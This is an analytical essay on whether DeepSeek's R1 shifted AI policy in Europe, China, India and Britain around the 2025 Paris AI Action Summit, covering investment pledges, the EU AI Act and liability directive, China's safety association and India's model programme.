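France and the European Commission had decided to seek more AI investment and lighter rules before DeepSeek released R1. The model gave European leaders a hopeful example, but nothing connects it with the money they announced in Paris or the law the Commission dropped that evening. Both decisions came mostly from Europe's worries about its own economy, and American pressure may also have contributed.

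### France and the AI Act

In March 2018 President Macron told *Wired* that Europe needed its own approach to AI, distinct from the American one led by private companies and the Chinese one led by the state. France adopted a national AI strategy the same year. When Clara Chappaz, the digital minister, reported to parliament on the summit, she reminded members that the strategy long predated it and had already received €2.5 billion (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025).

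France had also resisted regulation. The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, with strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had a company to protect, the Paris start-up Mistral, which develops open-weight models. An expert at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) called Mistral a "French nugget" that the government had wanted to shield in the negotiations.

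France lost most of that argument. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful. Days later, and thirteen months before R1 came out, Macron was already complaining that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent.

France's position had hardly changed by March 2025. Chappaz said she would make sure that France applied the act in a way that favoured innovation. She also said that the act's original purpose, which France had supported, was to regulate uses and not the technology. That was a fair account of what France had wanted, but it left out the rules on models that France had failed to stop.

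### Draghi's report and the Compass

The Commission moved in the same direction in 2024. In January it launched a support package for AI start-ups, including "AI factories" where they could use the EU's public supercomputers. In September Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on the European economy that the Commission had requested. He found that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution and that American developers had built about 70% of the main AI models since 2017. He blamed low investment, a divided market and overlapping regulation, and called for another €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year.

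Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made Draghi's report central to her second term. In November 2024 she told the European Parliament that her new Commission's first major initiative would be a "Competitiveness Compass", a plan to act on his advice. The Commission published the plan on 29 January 2025, promising to cut companies' reporting work by at least a quarter and to build much larger computing centres for AI.

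The Commission could not have devised the Compass in response to DeepSeek, because it had first scheduled the plan for 15 January, five days before R1's release. It postponed the Compass when von der Leyen caught pneumonia. The plan eventually came out two days after technology shares crashed, so officials could have added a sentence about DeepSeek in those two days.

Observers in Paris disagreed about how new the European position was. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described "a significant change" from policies that had until recently been almost entirely about safety. That description is accurate for the summits but less so for the EU, which had been paying for AI infrastructure for a year. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) more accurately says that Europe had "quietly transformed" its approach over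 the previous year.

### France's €109 billion

Macron announced on television on 9 February that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years. Most of it was for data centres. Piquard (2025), in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés*, an article for Le Monde, listed the main pledges:

| Investor | Amount | Made public |
|---|---|---|
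| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | €30–50 billion | 6 February |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment fund | €20 billion by 2030 | 8 February |
| Bpifrance, the French public investment bank | €10 billion by 2029 | 7 February |
| Iliad, a French telecoms group | €3 billion | 7 February |
| Mistral | "several billion" | By 9 February |

Without Mistral, these pledges add up to between €63 billion and €83 billion. The Emirati pledge alone could vary by €20 billion, so the €109 billion total was more precise than the pledges it was based on. Macron called the money private, although Piquard's list includes a state-owned bank.

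DeepSeek is unlikely to have influenced these announcements, though this cannot be ruled out because none of them gives the date on which talks began. Only two weeks passed between the market fall and Macron's broadcast, and a data centre needs land, a power connection and a lender before anyone can sensibly promise billions for it. Macron told the summit that his government had already identified 35 sites with the help of local authorities. After R1, investors would also have had a reason to promise less, because AI might need fewer chips.

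Stargate is more likely than DeepSeek to have influenced the French position, at least in how Macron presented the €109 billion total. He called it the French equivalent of the American plan. France has about a fifth of the population of the United States, and a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion was about €97 billion at the time. The French total was therefore slightly larger per person, which suggests that someone in Paris had made the same calculation. MGX, one of the Emirati investors in the French plan, was also a backer of Stargate.

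### What was new in InvestAI?

On 11 February von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this through a separate group, the European AI Champions Initiative. The EU's part was the remaining €50 billion, including a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories".

Even the €50 billion was not all new public money. The European Commission would take its first contributions from existing programmes, such as its research fund Horizon Europe, according to its announcement *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Member states could add money from the regional development funds they already received. The EU would use its share to absorb some of the risk for other investors, so the size of the plan depended on whether they invested.

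Von der Leyen also praised the €10 billion of public money that the EU and its members had earlier arranged to invest in the smaller AI factories. She told the summit that Europe had set up 12 of these factories. In its announcement the same day, the Commission said it had selected seven in December and would name five more soon.

The gigafactories were a bigger commitment than the existing factories, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, some four times as many. But they were already in the Compass, and von der Leyen had for some time been promoting a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries share. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, given on the summit's first day, she compared the gigafactories with projects that "leading AI players" had announced in the United States, but not with anything in China.

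### "Back in the race"

Macron and von der Leyen both used race framing freely in Paris. Neither named DeepSeek in their speeches.

Macron told CNN on 6 February that Europe was "not in the race today" and was lagging behind the United States and China, as Ataman and Quest reported in *Europe ‘not in the AI race today,’ French President Macron says*. Four days later he told the summit, "We are back in the race now." By then he had investments to announce, but European AI models had not changed. He made the remark in a passage about data centres, and the only foreign development he mentioned alongside his own plans was "some big recent announcements made in the US", according to the full text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

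Von der Leyen mentioned the race four times in her main address, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). She rejected the idea that Europe had arrived too late, saying that the AI race was "far from over" and leadership was "still up for grabs". She thought Europe's best chance was to apply AI to industry, where it had good data and know-how, instead of copying other countries' strengths.

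The two leaders also promised simpler rules, but they said little about which ones. Macron's most quoted line was that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Duball's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* presented this as a possible rethink of Europe's regulation. In the official text, Macron says "synchronize" and then discusses authorisations, clinical trials and the slowness of European procedures. He promised to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral after the 2019 fire. So in that speech he was mainly offering investors faster permits. He was blunter with CNN, calling for an end to "some crazy regulations" and for closer alignment with the United States, but CNN's report does not identify the regulations.

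Von der Leyen defended the AI Act before promising to "cut red tape". She argued that the Act gave companies one set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones, and that safety was in the interest of business. Hersey thought the EU had begun "retreating on AI regulation" during the summit, under heavy pressure. Von der Leyen spoke directly after Vance, but she was reading a prepared text, and the Compass had contained the same promise two weeks earlier.

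### Encouragement from a cheap open model

Americans who cited R1 mostly worried about losing their lead. Europe was not in the lead, and some Europeans found the news encouraging. They reasoned that if a little-known company could come close to OpenAI with a few thousand chips, Europe might not be too late. Pajot, who thought the comparison with Sputnik was overdone, wrote that R1 challenged Europe's role in a contest that now seemed "less rigid and more open".

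Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, made the fullest official statement of this view. On 5 February she told the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament that DeepSeek showed open source was a cheaper, more agile and more competitive route for newcomers. She added that Mistral and Kyutai, a French research laboratory, had already chosen open source. She said France wanted a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese, with smaller open models for particular uses. The minutes are in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025).

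R1 was thus a new but awkward argument for an old French policy. Bouverot criticised DeepSeek's model for slanted answers on some political questions, and Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, objected that it was not fully open source. DeepSeek was also competing with Mistral for the same customers. Value the Markets' *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris* observed that R1 put China's interests "in line with France's", but Ataman and Quest pointed out that it had put pressure on Mistral.

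At the hearing, Sophia Chikirou, a member of parliament from the radical left, asked why France had not blocked DeepSeek as Italy had. Christelle D'Intorni, a member from the right, asked whether France could attract investment on the scale of Stargate. The committee's chairman, Bruno Fuchs, said China had "quickly replied" to Stargate with DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek had released R1 the day before Trump announced Stargate. At Chappaz's hearing in March, the acting chair made the same mistake, placing R1 a week after Stargate. The two events were unrelated, but people who expected a race took R1 for a response to Stargate.

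A few days later, Macron in effect answered Chikirou's question. He told interviewers that it made no sense "to ban a technology because of where it comes from", according to Storyboard18's *French President Emmanuel Macron rules out banning China’s DeepSeek* (2025). He said France would look carefully at any non-European technology that might affect its sovereignty, as it had done before. This was the closest he came to a policy on DeepSeek, and he presented it as France's existing policy.

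Europe's spending plans suggest that R1 made it more confident but not more ambitious. A government that had taken DeepSeek's efficiency as its model might have moved money from computing centres to small research teams. The EU instead planned sites with nearly 50 times as many chips as DeepSeek had used to train V3. Macron was aiming for a fifth of the world's data centres, at a time when Europe had only 3% to 5% of its computing power. These plans are defensible, since efficient methods work even better on more hardware. But they follow the example of Stargate, and European leaders had wanted more computing power before either Stargate or R1 was announced.

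One line in von der Leyen's speech may reflect R1's influence. She said she wanted developers to compete on how innovative they were, "not just on their access to chips", but she was explaining why Europe should give more companies access to chips.

Macron's tone did change. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, found his language on AI sharper than before, though it traced French efforts at digital independence back to rules on cloud computing in 2021. He urged European companies to buy European AI, and said Americans, Chinese and Indians all preferred a good product made at home. R1 may have contributed to the change, as may Trump's tariff threats, which Macron was discussing the same week.

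### The AI Liability Directive

On the evening of 11 February, hours after Vance's speech, the Commission published its 2025 work programme and announced in an annex that it intended to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. Among European positions, the one on this directive seems the most likely to have changed in Paris.

The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems sue. Victims often cannot find out how a system reached its decision, so they cannot prove that a company's mistake caused the damage. The directive would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, judges could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output unless the company proved otherwise.

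The official reason for the withdrawal was "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, and there is good evidence for it. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, from the international law firm Bird & Bird, describes national governments as indifferent to the proposal from the beginning. After more than two years, they had held only preliminary discussions. The EU was also extending its law on defective products to software, which made some people doubt that it needed both. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was responsible for the file in the European Parliament's internal market committee, called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in a draft opinion (Euronews, 2025).

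The proposal still had some support. The Commission had sent out an updated version in July 2024. Poland, which chaired the member states' meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing work on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the legal affairs committee, also wanted to continue.

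The case for Vance's influence depends on timing. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reported that the Commission added the directive to its list of withdrawals in the final version of its work programme. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called the decision a surprise. If the directive was not on the list in an earlier draft, something made officials change their minds late.

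Vance's speech may not have caused the withdrawal. He attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, but mentioned neither this directive nor the AI Act. The Commission's programme contained 37 withdrawals, and the press had expected it to drop some long-delayed digital proposals. The Commission adopted the programme on the day Vance spoke, which left very little time for the speech to influence it. Officials could have anticipated American complaints, though, because the administration's views were already known. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis on the German legal website Verfassungsblog, accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor.

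The timing of the directive's withdrawal does not suggest that DeepSeek influenced it, and none of the published explanations mentions DeepSeek. Competition with Chinese companies is also a weak explanation, because the directive would have covered Chinese systems that harmed people in Europe as well as European ones. In line with the Compass, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told members of the European Parliament in April that the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing new ones.

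The Commission most likely chose to withdraw the directive because it wanted to show it was serious about simplification and because few governments would miss the proposal. According to Hersey, it left the European Parliament and the member states a chance to argue for keeping the directive. They did not save it, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

### Those who defended the rules

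The AI Act's defenders denied that Europe had to choose between regulation and growth. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Commission office that oversees the act, argued on the eve of the summit that rules create demand. "You need to trust AI if you want to have demand for AI," she said, as quoted by Hersey (2025) in *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France*. Demand then gives companies a reason to invest. The argument is plausible for hospitals and banks, which are unlikely to buy systems they cannot trust. It is less obviously true of the public, who had just made DeepSeek's app the most downloaded in America without waiting for it to be vetted.

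Benoît Tabaka of Google France told the parliamentary hearing that unstable European rules, especially on AI, were holding back investment in data centres, and that investment should speed up once the law was settled. Companies usually cite such uncertainty as a reason to regulate less, but it is also a reason not to reopen a law that has just passed.

Voss and Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, defended the liability directive on similar grounds. Voss told colleagues that Europe needed common liability rules "to create a true digital single market". Without them, a company selling AI across the EU would face different national rules on who pays for damage. Von der Leyen had made the same argument for the AI Act on the day her Commission abandoned the directive. In *Op-ed*, Lagodinsky (2025) accepted that Europe needed less red tape but argued that this "so-called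 simplification" would harm competitiveness and consumers.

Campaigners were angrier. Claire Fernandez of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, told Hersey that Macron had put on "a Trumpian show of force" and that the summit had ignored the harm AI does to people and the environment. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, said in Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'* that "action" should also mean dealing with harms that researchers could already see. R1 had no bearing on such objections, because a biased system for choosing job applicants does the same damage however far behind China is.

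The Carnegie Endowment (2025) worried that Europe might lose its credibility as a guardian of digital rights in the longer term if it retreated. It also accepted that overly strict rules could drive innovation abroad, and thought the outcome would depend on what the EU did next.

### The digital omnibus

The EU then postponed part of the AI Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused. In September Draghi called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems, most of which were due to take effect in August 2026. On 19 November the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would delay the rules by up to 16 months for most high-risk systems, and by up to a year for AI built into products such as machinery, where the rules were not due until August 2027.

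This was a real change of position, because the Commission had ruled out a delay only four months before. Its main stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and many countries had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for business, in line with the Compass. It did not cite DeepSeek as a reason for the package.

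The Commission did not officially cite American pressure as a reason for the delay either, but this explanation is harder to dismiss. In August Trump had threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market, but it was unlikely to admit giving way. Still, European companies were also asking for the delay and the standards really were late, so the Commission had sufficient reasons without American pressure.

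In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to the postponement, with fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those in products. They largely kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models. France had fought those rules in 2023, and they bear most directly on a European company trying to compete with DeepSeek. Keeping them suggests that R1 did not frighten Europe into deregulating, since they are the rules it would then have been expected to cut first.

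## Did DeepSeek change the positions of China, India and the United Kingdom?

Of the three countries, India is the most likely to have changed a plan because of DeepSeek. Ten days after R1's release, a minister promised an Indian model within six to ten months, although the project and its budget were already nearly a year old. China attracted more attention in Paris than at earlier summits but kept to positions it had held since 2023. The British government had set out its approach to AI a week before R1's release, and nothing links its refusal to sign the Paris statement to DeepSeek.

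### China before R1

President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) sees this as an example of how Beijing often launches a Chinese version of an idea shortly before joining an international one, because a policy with Chinese roots is easier to sustain at home.

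When Xi visited France in May 2024, he and Macron issued a joint declaration on AI. They promised to act against its risks, protect personal data and narrow the digital divide, with the UN at the centre of international cooperation, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance* (2024). China also said it was willing to take part in the French summit. China had therefore agreed to most of the themes of the Paris statement nine months before signing it.

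On 24 December 2024, the day before it posted V3, DeepSeek signed a set of AI Safety Commitments with 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai). They promised to fund safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, accept more outside scrutiny and study the risks of the most advanced AI, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. A state think tank asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on what they had done.

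Singer points out that some of the Chinese text's wording is identical to the commitments companies had made in Seoul. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed those at the summit. The Seoul signatories agreed to define risks that no model should be allowed to pose, and to plan what they would do if a model came close. The Chinese text puts much less weight on such red lines. Singer suggests that the government did not want to look restrictive while it was counting on AI for economic growth.

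The Chinese commitments are voluntary and had little visible effect on R1, which DeepSeek released four weeks later. When Anthropic tested the model, it answered most questions about biological weapons.

On 21 January, the day after R1's release, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that uncontrolled competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI notes that senior officials seldom use the term and had not applied it to international AI competition before. Ding said China would not take part in "reckless international competition", and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. R1 is unlikely to have prompted the warning, because almost no politician was discussing the model yet. Beijing also had an interest in criticising competition, since it wanted Washington to lift its export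 controls.

### Beijing's choice of delegate

China sent a more senior official to Paris than to the earlier summits. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, had led its delegation at Bletchley Park, and nobody of high rank went to Seoul. Zhang Guoqing, who came to Paris as Xi's special representative, was a vice-premier and one of the 24 members of the Communist Party's Politburo. Dang's *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit* mentioned DeepSeek's success alongside the news of Zhang's trip but did not report that the success had led to the trip.

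China's attendance was not a reaction to R1. The Connexion's *Trump and Musk invited to an AI summit in France, says Macron* reports that Macron said on 19 November 2024 that he had invited China, India and the United States. When the Chinese foreign ministry announced Zhang's visit on 7 February, its spokesman said the visit carried out what Xi and Macron had agreed the previous May, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025).

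It is less clear when Beijing decided to send a vice-premier. In early February, Macron's office was promising only "very high level" American and Chinese representatives, according to AFP's *France pitches AI summit as 'wake-up call' for Europe*. On 4 February, *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) named Ding as China's representative. If Beijing ever planned to send Ding, it lowered the rank of its delegation after the DeepSeek shock by sending Zhang instead, since Ding belonged to the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee and Zhang did not.

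There are simpler explanations than DeepSeek for why China sent a higher-ranking official to Paris than to Bletchley Park. Macron had invited heads of state and discussed the summit with Xi in person, and the United States was sending its vice president. Zhang was also responsible for industry and information technology, so he suited a summit that France had devoted largely to investment and the use of AI.

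### More attention, same speech

Zhang told the summit that China wanted to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He cited Xi's 2023 initiative and invited the world's software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Xinhua's official report, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), does not mention DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by a participant, described the government delegation as "quite low-key".

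The French were keener to talk about DeepSeek. Rojas reported that by 4 February Macron's office was describing "talks" about hosting DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France, Europe or the world?*, Hersey (2025) reported that on the summit's first day the French government said only that it had spoken to Liang about coming. Even if the contact began before R1, it is hard to imagine the president's office discussing Liang with reporters in December. R1 clearly raised his standing in Paris, and it probably raised China's a little too.

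Liang's standing rose at home as well. By 28 January Premier Li Qiang had asked him to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, and Liang later met Xi. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that after R1's release China gave more priority to AI as a source of growth, to spreading its use and to making domestic chips and software. China already had these aims, but R1 may have made its leaders pursue them faster. Most of the evidence for this comes from after the summit.

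### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made the most revealing Chinese remarks in Paris. She appeared at a Tony Blair Institute forum with Bengio, who had led the *International AI Safety Report*.

Fu argued that open source makes AI safer because more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses. She was more worried about large companies that keep their models completely closed. Bengio replied that criminals and other bad actors could misuse open models, but accepted that openness makes problems easier to find. This account comes from *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by CISS at Tsinghua, her university.

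Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Outsiders can study R1 in ways they cannot study o1, and a developer can correct the flaws they find before releasing its next model. But it cannot correct the copies that people have already downloaded, so openness helps less if a released model turns out to be dangerous. R1 strengthened Fu's case by giving China a famous open model to defend. Chinese companies had already agreed in their December commitments to take safety measures for open-source projects.

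Fu also told Bengio that his report was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 pages of the 400-page Chinese translation. Hersey thought she was disparaging the report. In the university's account, which omits the remark, she said that the report had received a lot of attention in China and that one of its conclusions was "particularly thought provoking". Both versions may be accurate. The report, which Chinese scientists had also worked on, had come out less than two weeks earlier, and complaining about its length is not the same as rejecting its findings.

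Fu thought American companies still led in the most advanced AI, while China led in using it in the real economy. She blamed American efforts to block Chinese technology for "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". If R1 had made her more confident, she showed it mainly by defending open source.

### China's answer to the safety institutes

On 11 February, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event, presenting it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its eight founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

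The plan for CnAISDA predates DeepSeek's January 2025 releases by months, so China probably did not conceive it to reassure people about DeepSeek. Chinese experts discussed setting up such an institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and the next month the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Singer and colleagues report that in September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the UN that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is a literal translation of the association's Chinese name. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) also identifies a website with the same Chinese name that dated from September 2024 or earlier.

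China had a practical reason to launch the association in Paris. It was not a member of the international network of safety institutes when the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, in DigiChina's view partly because it had no institute to send. The Paris summit was the next large gathering of the people China wanted to meet.

CnAISDA was also a modest commitment. Some of its members test AI models, but the association itself mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

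Later in February 2025, the Chinese government added AI to the dangers that officials must monitor under its national emergency plan. Concordia AI traces this to the party's July 2024 decision. China's 2024 AI declaration with France also lasted. When Macron visited China in December 2025, the two governments cited it as one of the foundations for new promises on global governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025).

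R1 brought China more attention and may have made Chinese leaders more ambitious about using AI, but it is not known to have led China to make any new promises in Paris.

### India's plan for its own model

On 30 January 2025, three days after technology shares crashed, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited companies and researchers to build Indian foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses). He expected results in six to ten months, Keshri reported in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper. The invitation looked like a direct response to DeepSeek.

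However, India had been planning to build models since at least 7 March 2024, when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion). *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, lists the programme's parts. Almost a fifth of the money was for an innovation centre that would develop Indian models trained on Indian data.

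By 7 February, the government had also approved 2.35 billion rupees (about $27 million) for BharatGen, a separate project in which six technical institutes were building a model for India's many languages. The institutes could hardly have organised it in the 18 days since R1's release.

| Part of the plan | Before R1 | Announced on 30 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian models | Aim and budget in the IndiaAI Mission (March 2024) | Call for proposals, with a target of six to ten months |
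| Shared computing | Tender opened on 16 August 2024, with a target of 10,000 chips | 18,693 chips on offer from ten companies |
| Safety | "Safe & Trusted AI" projects, with 0.2% of the budget | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| DeepSeek's models | No known plan | Hosting on Indian servers after security checks |

The call for proposals was new, but it may have been due anyway. Developers could not train large models under the programme until the government had found chips for them. MeitY opened the financial bids for those chips on 22 January, two days after R1's release and five days before the market fall, and inviting developers to apply was the natural next step. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) also set out seven criteria for judging proposals and several forms of funding, which officials would have struggled to draw up in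 three days.

India was about to co-chair the Paris summit, which gave it another reason to make announcements that week. Vaishnaw presented the model programme together with a safety institute, the results of the chip tender and 18 projects for using AI in areas such as farming.

The deadline is more likely to show DeepSeek's influence, because a minister can set a target at short notice without any new money. MeitY's description of the mission gives no date for India to have its own model, so Vaishnaw may have chosen the short deadline because Indians were asking why they had no DeepSeek. But without an earlier timetable for comparison, nobody can say whether R1 sped up the programme or only made its supporters more optimistic.

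Vaishnaw used DeepSeek to defend India's existing AI budget. When critics complained that India was investing much less in AI than other countries, he answered that DeepSeek had built a "very very powerful model" for $5.5 million. Kowatek's *India lauds Chinese AI lab DeepSeek* reported the remark.

The Indian government also boasted that it had about nine times as many chips as DeepSeek, according to its Press Information Bureau. That implies DeepSeek had about 2,080 chips, close to the 2,048 on which it trained V3. The government was therefore comparing every chip that ten companies had offered to rent out, including some much weaker ones, with the chips DeepSeek had used to train one model.

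In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, as the first company to build a model under the programme. Vaishnaw's ten months expired at the end of November. Sarvam presented its large models at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a little over a year after his announcement.

### Hosting DeepSeek in India

Vaishnaw's promise to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers is the better example of a new decision, because he could not have made it without those models. India had banned more than 300 apps and services with links to China since 2020, including TikTok, so letting a Chinese model run on government-subsidised computers was a surprising exception.

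It also fit India's existing policy. The government was mainly concerned that the app would send Indians' data to China, and R1's open weights removed that problem. PTI's *India to Create Own Foundational AI Model* reported that Vaishnaw made the offer in answer to questions about privacy. It was therefore a smaller commitment than a formal policy.

India's decisions on DeepSeek fit Kingdon's account of advocates who wait for a problem they can attach their solution to. The Indian model, the shared chips and the preference for keeping data at home were already in place. DeepSeek gave the government a reason to promise quick results and to trust a particular Chinese product more than it otherwise would have.

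### Modi in Paris

Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to the summit just before Vance on 11 February. He called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards", and Vance then said nearly the opposite. Modi also asked countries to develop open-source systems, build data sets free from bias and make the technology useful to ordinary people.

India had worked with France on these subjects long before DeepSeek became famous. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that an Indian and a French official co-chaired a group on AI governance, with members from 29 countries, which met for seven months before the summit. R1 made Modi's appeal for open source more topical, but Hersey pointed out that India already had open-source projects and was selling government technology abroad.

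Modi also dismissed fears that machines would become more intelligent than people, saying that "no one holds the key to our collective future" except humans. India's new safety institute reflected a similar view. MeitY tasked it with adapting safety research to the country's languages and society. Singer and colleagues note that India did not discuss losing control of advanced AI when it announced the institute.

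### British policy a week before R1

Britain's position had changed more than China's or India's since the Bletchley Park summit, but the change came before R1. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. But by January 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer was saying that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", as quoted in Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

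Starmer was speaking at the launch of the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January, a week before DeepSeek released R1. The plan was mainly about computing power, investment and the use of AI in public services. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* said the plan put innovation first and "scarcely mentioned safety". The British government, like the French, had therefore chosen growth as its main theme independently of DeepSeek.

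### Why Britain did not sign

Starmer did not attend the Paris summit and sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The government then refused to sign the summit's statement, citing the "national interest". A spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security.

The British objections were fair, because the statement was vague about what governments should do next and a footnote limited it to civil uses of AI. They differed from the American objections, which were to words such as "inclusive" and to the role of the UN. CSIS took the British explanation at face value.

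Yet vague texts are usually easy to sign, and Britain had signed declarations at both earlier summits. An analyst at Ifri found Britain's refusal more surprising than the American one because the Bletchley declaration "went roughly in the same direction". Britain could have signed and published its reservations, as countries often do with non-binding texts.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the British government did not want to side against the United States. Starmer was trying to stay on good terms with Trump, who had recently taken office and had just raised tariffs on steel imports to 25%. Signing would have gained Britain very little, and a public disagreement with Trump might have harmed it.

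The New Delhi summit a year later supports this explanation. Britain and the United States both signed the declaration there, although it was also non-binding and dealt mainly with sharing the benefits of AI. British ministers may have found it clearer than the Paris statement, but it was not about national security. The two governments have made the same choice at all four summits. Four cases are too few to prove that one followed the other, especially since close allies often agree, but they make the official explanation look incomplete.

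Britain's concern about security was older than DeepSeek's R1. When the government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it planned to test whether powerful models could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, thought the British comments might contain a veiled warning about China, but the spokesman did not name any country, and Britain had itself invited China to Bletchley Park.

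### From safety to security

On 14 February, three days after refusing to sign the summit declaration, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

This fits the theory that Britain was adjusting to Washington. Vance had just told the summit that he had not come to talk about safety, and he had attacked European governments for policing opinions. Changing the institute's name and excluding free speech from its work made it more appealing to the Trump administration. CSIS heard rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too, which it did in June.

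The institute's change of name is weaker evidence of a change in policy, because cyberattacks and weapons had been central to its work from the start and it went on testing frontier models. In 2026 it worked with its American counterpart to assess the computer-security capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.
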